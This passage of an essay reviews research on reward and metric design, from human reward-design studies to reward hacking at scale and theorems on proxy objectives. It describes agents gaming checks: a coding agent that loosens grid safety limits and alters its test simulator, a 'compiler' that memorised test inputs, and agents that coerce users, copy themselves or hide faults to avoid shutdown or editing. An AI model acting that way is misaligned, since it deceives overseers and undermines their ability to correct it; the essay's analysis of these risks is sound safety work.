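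Participants designed rewards by trial and error, trying 4.1 different ones on average. After each attempt they could watch the agent and see a graph of the task metric. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it also did best on the task metric. This was true for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that would lead even a perfect learner to fall short of the best result on the task metric.

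The participants were experts only in a loose sense. They included 17 PhD students and seven undergraduates, and passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify. But their way of working is common. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it.

### Why scoring each step gives the wrong total

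Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state seemed. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This participant assigned a reward of 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both.

These numbers are a reasonable ranking of single moments, but a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent either stays at the water or makes one successful trip:

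| Behaviour over 28 steps | Designer's reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water and keeps drinking | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |
| Walks 9 steps to the food, eats for 10, walks 9 steps back thirsty | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 | 10 |

The agent earns more by never eating. The example ignores brief spells of thirst at the water, but it also makes the trip to the food look better than it is, because the agent would get thirsty before reaching the food on about 61% of nine-step walks. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely.

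Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating, and knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but that participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for this state. The reward function worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but kept the agent at the water when they were in opposite corners.

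### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the rewards with three standard algorithms. They called a participant's final choice overfitted if a reward the participant had discarded beat it with at least one of these algorithms by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, or four steps per run. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them had discarded a reward that achieved about 28 steps without hunger per run with one algorithm, in favour of one that achieved about 0.2.

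The 68% overfitting rate probably understates how well participants can design rewards. A final reward counted as overfitted if it lost just one of several comparisons. Participants also knew that the researchers would test their reward with the algorithm and settings they had submitted, so they had little reason to make it work with others. Overfitting matters more for a company that replaces its learning algorithm every few months.

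In a larger computer experiment, researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and varied the discount factor, which determines how much a learner values later rewards compared with immediate ones. When they ranked the rewards by the task metric, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A reward that trains a good agent under some algorithm settings may therefore fail under others.

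One result supports training directly on measured outcomes. The researchers also compared 107 rewards that participants had written during their sessions and that worked in easy layouts. A plain copy of the task metric performed best with two of the four algorithms tested. The participants had a clear goal and a way to measure it, and many did worse by trying to help the agent learn. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as an aid to learning, so that changes to the aid don't alter the goal.

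### Published rewards

Researchers who have more than an hour also make such mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examined the rewards in 19 published papers on training self-driving cars. At least 13 included hints, which are rewards for behaviour that the designers thought would help, such as overtaking or staying near the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only the results of the drive. The paper proposes eight checks, three of which most of the rewards failed. Those three test whether the hints are safe, whether the reward ranks trips as people would, and whether it implies a reasonable tolerance for risk.

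Deciding what counts as a hint is partly subjective, and these were research projects rather than deployments on public roads. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes expert practice as trial and error that often ends in reward hacking. But it cites the same two studies, so it adds little independent evidence.

Benchmark designers can also leave loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the hand-written rewards for two simulated tasks, walking and crawling, don't require the humanoid to walk or crawl. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the successful trained policies.

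### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Designers often write a reward for someone else, such as a doctor or a head of support, who knows good results when they see them but can't express them as a formula. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check whether the reward matches that person's preferences before any training. The person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward ranks the same examples by their totals, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

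coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes on one trip in ten earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip.

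| Behaviour | Average reward | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes every time | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four behaviours form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The disagreement is serious, because this reward favours driving over staying parked unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. But the coefficient weights every pair equally. A reward whose only error was to rank a parked car above a safe trip would also score 0.67, although the resulting car would be useless rather than dangerous. A designer should check which pairs disagree as well as the score.

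Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners. In each round, participants chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, on behalf of an expert who had supposedly ranked 12 recorded runs. The researchers had in fact generated the ranking from the task metric. The better reward was the one that trained agents to spend more steps without hunger. Each participant worked under all three conditions:

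| Information besides the rewards and ranked runs | Better reward chosen | Average time | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The researchers deliberately made the choice hard by using rewards that had different scales and scored single moments, as most of Booth's participants had done. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they exclude the work of producing the ranking, which in practice might also be inconsistent or wrong.

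Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In a January 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips. One of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each pair. All participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, updated after every change.

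Landers trained on rewards from the six participants who saw the coefficient touched down on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. Those who saw it also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had designed a successful reward, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

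Tuning was still laborious: people made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model to agree with the preferences directly. This removes the hand-tuning, but the reward then comes from people's comparisons, as in RLHF.

### Finding the situations where a reward fails

Several rewards for Hungry-Thirsty failed only in the harder layouts, so a designer who tested only an easy one could miss the fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program that looks for revealing test situations. It treats the designer's current reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. It keeps track of other rewards that could explain the designer's choices so far, then picks the situation in which the designer's next choice should narrow them down most.

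The researchers tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who had to make a car merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. Even this simple scene had about 274,000 possible starting arrangements, too many to check by hand. The experts set the reward function's weights on quantities such as speed and distance from other cars, and revised them over four rounds. The test situations came from the program, a list of the most crowded scenes, or a random draw.

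Nobody knew the right weights, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, including rules against speeding, collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's help led to the fewest violations on average. Crowded scenes, which looked like the obvious tests, tended to repeat difficulties the experts had already dealt with. One scene the program chose, a fairly empty road, exposed a reward that made the car crash.

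The seven rules were an incomplete metric too. Some of the behaviour the experts rated worst, such as narrowly missing another car, broke none of them. Tailgating would not break them either, as He and Dragan point out. The experts noticed these faults because they watched the car drive. Watching a short simulation is easy, but reviewing millions of customer conversations is much harder.

Designing rewards for one situation at a time can also help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people wrote a separate reward for each situation, and a program combined them. Across a grid game and a robot-arm task, this took 51% less time than writing one reward for all situations, and it reduced the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new situations by 70%. The 30 participants in the grid game were online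 workers, not specialists. They were also shown the path the agent should take, so the study tested only whether they could turn a known aim into numbers.

### Most promising ideas fail

There is far more evidence on a related skill, predicting which changes will improve a metric. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected estimates of how many tested ideas improve a company's overall evaluation criterion:

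| Where the ideas were tested | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

Every company's success rate is low, even though teams built these features because they believed in them. The companies may count successes differently, so their ranking means little. At Microsoft, a third of the ideas made no significant difference and another third made things significantly worse, according to lecture slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016). *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a recent collection of 318 website tests, has a higher success rate. The new version won 137 tests (43%), the old one won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. That rate may partly reflect how the tests were selected.

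Even some of the apparent successes are due to luck. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work. With typical statistical settings, it will detect about eight of the 10, but about two of the other 90 will appear to succeed. So about a fifth of its apparent successes are false.

Researchers who design training methods have similar trouble. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 ways of improving automated reward design, some from published methods and some original, and found that only four clearly helped.

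This record supports Silver and Sutton's objection to judging actions before seeing their consequences. A company that launched every change its specialists recommended would release many useless changes and some harmful ones. The specialists probably still do better than chance, though nobody has run the same tests on randomly chosen changes.

But these specialists were judging whether ideas would raise a metric that someone had already chosen. If Bing had defined success as more queries and more revenue, its faulty release would have counted as one of the best ideas in the company's history. A team usually learns from its metric within weeks that an idea is bad, but if the metric itself is bad, the team may see only good results and needs other evidence to find the fault.

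The hints in Hungry-Thirsty were also guesses about how to reach a goal. Participants knew that the agent should eat as much as possible, but they misjudged which states would lead to that. Both kinds of evidence therefore support rewarding a result directly when people agree on it and can measure it. Neither shows how well people choose which result to reward.

### Small tasks and ordinary mistakes

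Designers in these studies never had to judge a system that understood the task better than they did. In Hungry-Thirsty, a computer can calculate the best policy for any reward, and anyone can find the error in the drinking example by adding up 28 steps. The lunar lander task has eight weights and a visible landing pad. The driving task had no known best reward, but the experts could watch the car and recognise a near miss.

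The failures therefore come from ordinary human mistakes, such as forgetting that rewards add up or testing only an easy layout. They can't show whether designers fall further behind as systems become more capable. Some of these mistakes became less common with simple help, such as a score that compares two rankings or a better choice of test situations.

Language models may take over part of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the rewards they write typically far surpass those written by people, at least on benchmark scores.

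## Whether metric designers face the same capability gap as raters

The strong version of the thesis is about agents that know more than their trainers, but the small-task experiments included none. A direct test would give raters and metric designers the same series of increasingly strong agents and compare their mistakes. Without such a test, the case rests on simulations, a theorem and arguments about how long people can keep repairing a metric.

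### Understanding an answer and foreseeing a strategy

Suppose a customer asks the support agent whether customs duty applies to a laptop sent back for repair. A rater has to know or find out whether the agent's answer is right. A designer who rewards conversations that stay closed for seven days doesn't need to know about customs duty, but does have to foresee what besides a right answer would stop the customer from writing again.

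| | Rater | Metric designer |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One answer, or which of two is better | Which results count, and how much |
| Number of judgments | Thousands or more | Perhaps a few dozen |
| Time for each | Minutes | Days or weeks |
| What the person must work out | Whether this answer is good | What a strong agent will do to raise the number |
| What the person can see | The answer, usually before its consequences | At first nothing; later the agent's behaviour and its results |
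| How to undo a mistake | Discard or outvote one judgment | Change the metric and retrain, if somebody notices and the harm is reversible |

As agents become more capable, their answers can become too difficult for raters to follow. They can also find more ways to raise a metric, which makes the designer's job harder even if every answer is easy to understand.

### Why the designer's gap may be smaller

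People can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A rater would have to assess the proposed treatment, which might depend on biology that nobody understands yet. Defining a cure still takes care. Five-year survival, for example, also rises when doctors detect more tumours that would never have caused harm. But oncologists already know about this problem and can avoid it without understanding the new treatment.

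The designer also has more time per decision. Rating a hundred thousand comparisons at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours. With the same amount of labour, a company could have five people work on its metric for about six months.

A designer can also look at what the metric produced. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a standard method for optimising under constraints, once used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The bad objective did no harm because Dantzig read each plan before following it. Inspection protects a company less well, since a trained agent may act thousands of times before anyone reads a log, but many faults are nearly as easy to recognise as the vinegar.

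Some recent evidence even suggests that stronger models exploit a flawed measure less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or filtering, while a hidden test might check a query that does both. The specification required the features to work together, so an honest solution should pass both sets.

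All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam did better on the hidden tests, so their visible and hidden scores were closer. This is encouraging for metric designers because the same incomplete tests were less misleading for the more capable models.

But the difference never disappeared. For Claude Code, one of the agents, it was between 43 and 48 percentage points. It also grew with the size of the task. The worst tenth of cases got about 27 points worse for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

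The difference in scores may also arise because a weak model can't make the parts of a database work together, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that memorised the tests. The trend may therefore show only that stronger models are better programmers. Still, people wrote the hidden tests, and they could do it because they knew how users would combine the features, so designers had enough foresight to test for this kind of fault.

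### Faults that appear only in stronger agents

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers took four simulations, wrote a "true" reward for each goal, and built nine faulty proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored them on the true reward.

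| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did larger agents do worse on the true reward? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
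| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led larger agents to do worse, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at some size. The clearest example is an agent that controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal included short commutes, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents above a certain size kept the car parked on the slip road.

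For example, suppose there are ten cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, each with 1.5 kilometres to drive. If the eleventh car merges, they all travel at 25 metres per second and take 60 seconds. If it stays on the slip road, the other ten travel at 30 metres per second and take 50 seconds each. While it waits, the average speed of all eleven is 27.3 metres per second, which is higher than if it had merged. But if it waits ten minutes before merging, the average journey time rises from 60 seconds to about 105.

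A designer who tested only small agents would have had no warning, because speed and commuting time had seemed to improve together in those tests. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have caught most of the bad proxies either. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking occurred even where the two had a strong positive correlation across runs. This is a problem for companies that validate a metric on past experiments, because the agent may change its behaviour only after the validation is over.

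The researchers also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88% on the Covid policies but only 57% when the proxy measured speed near the merge. Another scored 75% on the merge policies and 45% on the Covid ones. Each detector they reported did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of the five tasks.

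These results don't show that the designers couldn't understand the agents. Pan and colleagues put the faults in the proxies on purpose, and the problem with the parked car is obvious once it has stopped. Four of the proxies did no harm as agents grew, although one of them, the proxy for smooth movement, led to worse results when agents trained for longer. The insulin case also depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar, but their treatment cost more. At the study's prices, one avoided emergency visit ($1,350) pays for about 4,200 units of insulin ($0.32 each). A patient who can't afford the extra insulin would call this a failure, though a doctor might call it good treatment.

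The study does show that a metric can pass every test with one agent and fail with the next. Research on language models gives some reason to expect the same there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training reliably raised the reward the designers could observe, but hidden measures of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse. Methods that reduce reward hacking in smaller models also may not work in larger ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a group of training methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in no runs on a model with 70 billion, where hacking increased on average.

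Warning signs may appear before the hacking itself. According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking in one environment appeared only once the model's answers to direct questions also showed some understanding of how the evaluator worked. A developer could test for that knowledge before the model uses it, though it is unclear how well this would work in other environments.

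### When the repairs become too hard

A company that finds a flaw in its metric can fix it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) accepts that such fixes will work for a while but argues that they will eventually stop working. Machine learning lets people search an enormous number of strategies for ones that raise a measurable quantity, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Christiano contrasts persuading someone with helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. He expects people to notice when a measure no longer matches the goal, improve the measure and forbid the worst abuses. But as the whole system gets more complicated, "that job itself becomes too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". People will then have to choose their fixes by trial and error too, judging them by some other quantity that is easy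 to measure.

The support company's first agent might confuse customers into silence, so the company adds a penalty for confusing answers. The next version is clear but makes promises that nobody keeps, so the company adds a check on promises. After forty rounds, the metric has dozens of terms that affect one another, and nobody can work out what a new term would do without testing it. The company tries several candidate terms and keeps the one that gives the best customer retention after 90 days. It is now judging repairs by retention, so an agent that is good at keeping badly treated customers will pass.

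Facebook did something similar on a small scale when Zuckerberg made a correction to the ranking formula depend on how it affected MSI, the metric in dispute. But Facebook's staff understood the fault, so the company could choose whether to correct it. Christiano predicts that at some point nobody will understand such faults well enough to make that choice.

The argument is plausible, but it comes with no data on when this point would arrive, which probably differs by goal. A clerk with the rules can check in a few minutes whether the agent told a customer the correct refund rule, however clever the agent and however complicated the metric. It is much harder to tell whether a year of conversations with a chatbot has improved someone's judgment, and a company may already have only surveys and usage figures to go on.

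### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Marklund and colleagues try to show mathematically that a fixed objective becomes dangerous when the agent is capable enough. In their model, a designer assigns a true reward r*, between −1 and 1, to every possible outcome. The true reward is too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward r̂. The agent knows the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reached them.

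The central quantity is I(r*; r̂), the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. It measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about what the designer wants. A designer who sends the agent a message of k bits can't convey more than k bits about the true reward, whether the message is a formula or a set of human ratings.

The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points:

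| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V₀, the "contemporary value" | The best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes |
| V̄, the "primordial value" | The best expected true reward when a capable agent optimises a reward function chosen without that information |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of the true reward in that second case |
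| V† | The safety threshold, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀ |

A robot illustrates the difference between V₀ and V̄. A robot whose control network has random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. But if a superintelligent robot pursues a random goal, it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants, so V̄ can be far below V₀. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when the expected true reward falls below V†, which makes incompetence fairly safe by their definition.

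Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must carry:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − y)]

Each outcome has some probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real. Here p is the highest of these averages. The theorem requires that the true rewards of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true reward be independent of which outcomes the agent can reach. It also requires that the designer write the proxy without knowing the environment as the agent will.

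With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. A safe proxy needs at least 2,300 bits (less than a page of text) if p is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 trillion bits (about 290 gigabytes) if p is one in a trillion.

The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know what will be possible. In a simplified case from Marklund and colleagues, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to point to a safe outcome in every group. With a thousand groups, a designer who knew which one would be reachable could give a thousandth as much instruction. The factor is a precise version of the designer's capability gap because it comes from the difference between what the designer and the agent know about the agent's options.

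Marklund and colleagues apply the model to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after thinking of it, but there may be far too many other tricks to list.

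Marklund and colleagues say that the theorem also covers rewards learned from human comparisons. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a hundred thousand comparisons supply at most 100,000 bits. The support company's formula contains eight numbers and a few definitions, perhaps several hundred bits altogether. By this count, the designer gives the agent less information than the raters do, and both supply far less than a trillion bits.

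### How much the theorem proves

Those huge requirements depend on rewards being independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences have far more structure. If a company dislikes a lie about refunds in March, it will dislike the same lie in April. The company's agent can also measure people's reactions. A short rule such as "count a conversation only if the customer confirms that the money arrived" uses what thousands of customers know, so the designer doesn't have to supply it. This works only if the agent can't influence or fake the confirmations.

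A second theorem allows some structure by grouping outcomes with identical rewards. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because they assume that similar outcomes are about equally reachable, so a group is no easier to reach than its members. This seems too pessimistic for some groups. "The agent stops and passes the conversation to staff" covers a vast number of detailed outcomes, and an agent can nearly always reach one of them. If a group like that is almost certain to be reachable, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. The theorem then no longer shows that the proxy is unsafe, although this doesn't prove that the proxy is safe.

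The paper estimates that specifying one safe outcome in enough detail might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or V̄ for any real company.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do some good with a poor proxy, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that look best without any information and let the agent favour those with higher proxy rewards, at a cost for moving away from the starting mixture. The probability of each policy is then proportional to

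(its starting probability) × exp(λ × its expected proxy reward)

where λ is the strength of optimisation. Take an invented case with 1,000 policies that are equally likely at the start. Of these, 900 do nothing useful (proxy 0, true reward 0), 99 are helpful (proxy 1, true reward 1), and one exploits a loophole (proxy 2, true reward −1).

| λ | Probability of the loophole | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
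|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Moderate pressure mostly selects helpful policies, because they far outnumber the ones that exploit the loophole, but strong pressure selects those that exploit it. The theorem guarantees that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some value of λ beat V₀, provided that the starting policies actually differ in quality. It doesn't specify that value of λ. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy keeps rising after the best stopping point. In practice, developers limit λ by stopping training early or by penalising changes from an earlier version of the model, as in RLHF.

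The main theorem is hard to apply to current systems because it also assumes that the agent optimises the proxy almost perfectly and has full knowledge of its environment. Real training finds a policy that scores well among those it tries, and most models stop learning before release. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model doesn't explicitly optimise anything once it is in use, and they leave open when it would be safe. Near-perfect optimisation becomes a more realistic assumption as agents get better at planning.

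The objective also has to stay fixed, and companies often change theirs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating the proxy, but they leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to later work. In the simplified case, updating could help a great deal, because a designer who learns which group of outcomes is reachable needs instructions only for that group. But the designer has to learn this before the agent does something irreversible, and from evidence that the agent hasn't distorted.

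### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton build such updating into their proposal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they are, and the network would change the combination. Optimisation would happen at two levels, with the agent learning from many measurements at the lower level and a small amount of human feedback determining which measurements matter at the upper level.

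They expect this to catch serious errors. If an agent's goal were to make paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the agent can also game the feedback. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also depends on satisfaction, a powerful agent could pressure the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of measurements doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous when such an agent optimizes for it, even if the designer has a hundred measurements to combine.

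Byrnes argues that for some plans, feedback comes too late to correct an agent. If an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward, a low score afterwards changes nothing. This is his answer to the objection that a young agent would be too weak to coerce anyone and would learn not to try after bad feedback on its first clumsy attempts. The same concern applies to training an agent, looking for faults and fixing them, which Byrnes calls a great approach for today. An agent that plans well and wants something its programmers don't will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, and may hide the fault until they can no longer correct it.

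Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and thinks today's language models are different because they take much of their behaviour from human text. In a reply below the post, Byrnes expects the fix-and-retrain cycle to keep working for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. So the objection matters little to the support company this year. The company's problem with user-adjusted rewards is more ordinary: its misinformed customers are satisfied, so the network would learn from them that the current combination is fine.

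User feedback therefore brings back a human judge at the upper level, and that judge can still be wrong about anything that using the agent didn't reveal. Cursor's argument that every hack turns into a bug report has the same limit.

### Treating the metric as evidence

Another reply changes what the agent does with the metric it receives. Under inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in the paper with the lava example, the robot treats the stated reward as a clue about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that works well in those. Formally, the probability that a designer with true goal w* writes the reward w̃ is proportional to

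exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the designer's situations)

where β represents how good the robot thinks the designer is at this. The robot works backwards from w̃ to the goals that could have led to it.

The engineer in the example thought only of grass and dirt. On a map without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that forbids it produce the same behaviour, so the engineer's choice is no evidence for either. The robot is left unsure about lava and plans for the worst case. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. A path through the lava takes 4 steps and a path around it takes 10:

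| Path | If the engineer doesn't mind lava | If lava costs 50 points | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 16 | −34 | −34 |
| Around it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The robot goes around the lava. If it assigned only a 10% chance to lava being bad and maximised its average score, it would go through, for an expected 11 points instead of 10. Its caution therefore comes from both uncertainty and planning for the worst case.

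The researchers tested inverse reward design on small simulated maps, with no lava in the designer's version and 5% lava in the robot's. Robots that used the method entered the lava far less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had no label for lava and had to notice that the ground looked unfamiliar. Results were worse for every method when a classifier first sorted the ground into the familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

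This addresses the designer's failure to foresee every case, without requiring the designer to become wiser. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. A support agent built this way might pass every unusual request to staff, which would often be right but would give up some of the new strategies that make outcome training attractive. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer questions instead, but that again depends on the designer's understanding.

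Inverse reward design also assumes that the metric works in the situations the designer had in mind. The hospital software failed on ordinary patients, whom its designers did have in mind. An agent using inverse reward design would take the choice of cost as evidence that the hospital wanted those patients ranked by cost. The agent also needs a realistic model of what the designer expected. Suppose the traffic designer expected the car to merge, as small agents do. A stronger agent that works out its own best strategy for the designer's road might infer that the designer wanted the car parked. To avoid this, it would have to model how the designer expected an agent to behave, which is much harder. The experiments used simulated designers, linear rewards and a simple theory of human error, so they did not address these problems.

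### Asking an AI to help design the metric

If agents are becoming too capable for human designers to keep up with, a company could use a model as capable as the agents to look for faults in the metric before training. This could help a great deal if people can check the model's findings.

A manager can easily check a loophole that the assistant reports, even one the manager couldn't have found. The assistant might write a conversation in which the agent earns full credit by promising a refund that will never arrive. The manager can read it, run it through the metric and see that the score is wrong. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* uses a similar standard when it has language models grade descriptions of exploits, with the top grade going to an explanation complete enough for another agent to reproduce the exploit.

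An assurance that no loopholes remain is harder to check, because there is nothing to reproduce. Suppose a metric has 100 loopholes and the assistant finds 95 of them. If training has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other five, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one. The company could test the assistant by planting faults in the metric and counting how many it reports. But people can plant only faults they can think of, and the assistant's success at finding those may be weak evidence that it would find others.

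A company might also let the assistant write the metric and have the human designer approve it. The designer then becomes a rater who judges a metric instead of an answer. If the assistant's training rewarded it for getting its proposals approved, it could learn to make bad metrics look sensible, just as the model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to defend wrong answers. It helps that the designer can spend weeks on one proposal, but if the proposal takes longer than that to understand, the designer is in the same position as an evaluator who has three minutes to judge an answer.

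Christiano also raises a problem with automated safeguards in general. If people have to rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, training shapes the supervisors too, and they may drift in the same way as the systems they supervise. Using an assistant from a different developer makes a shared fault less likely, but a company can't be sure it has avoided one.

### When the designer's gap is smaller, equal or different

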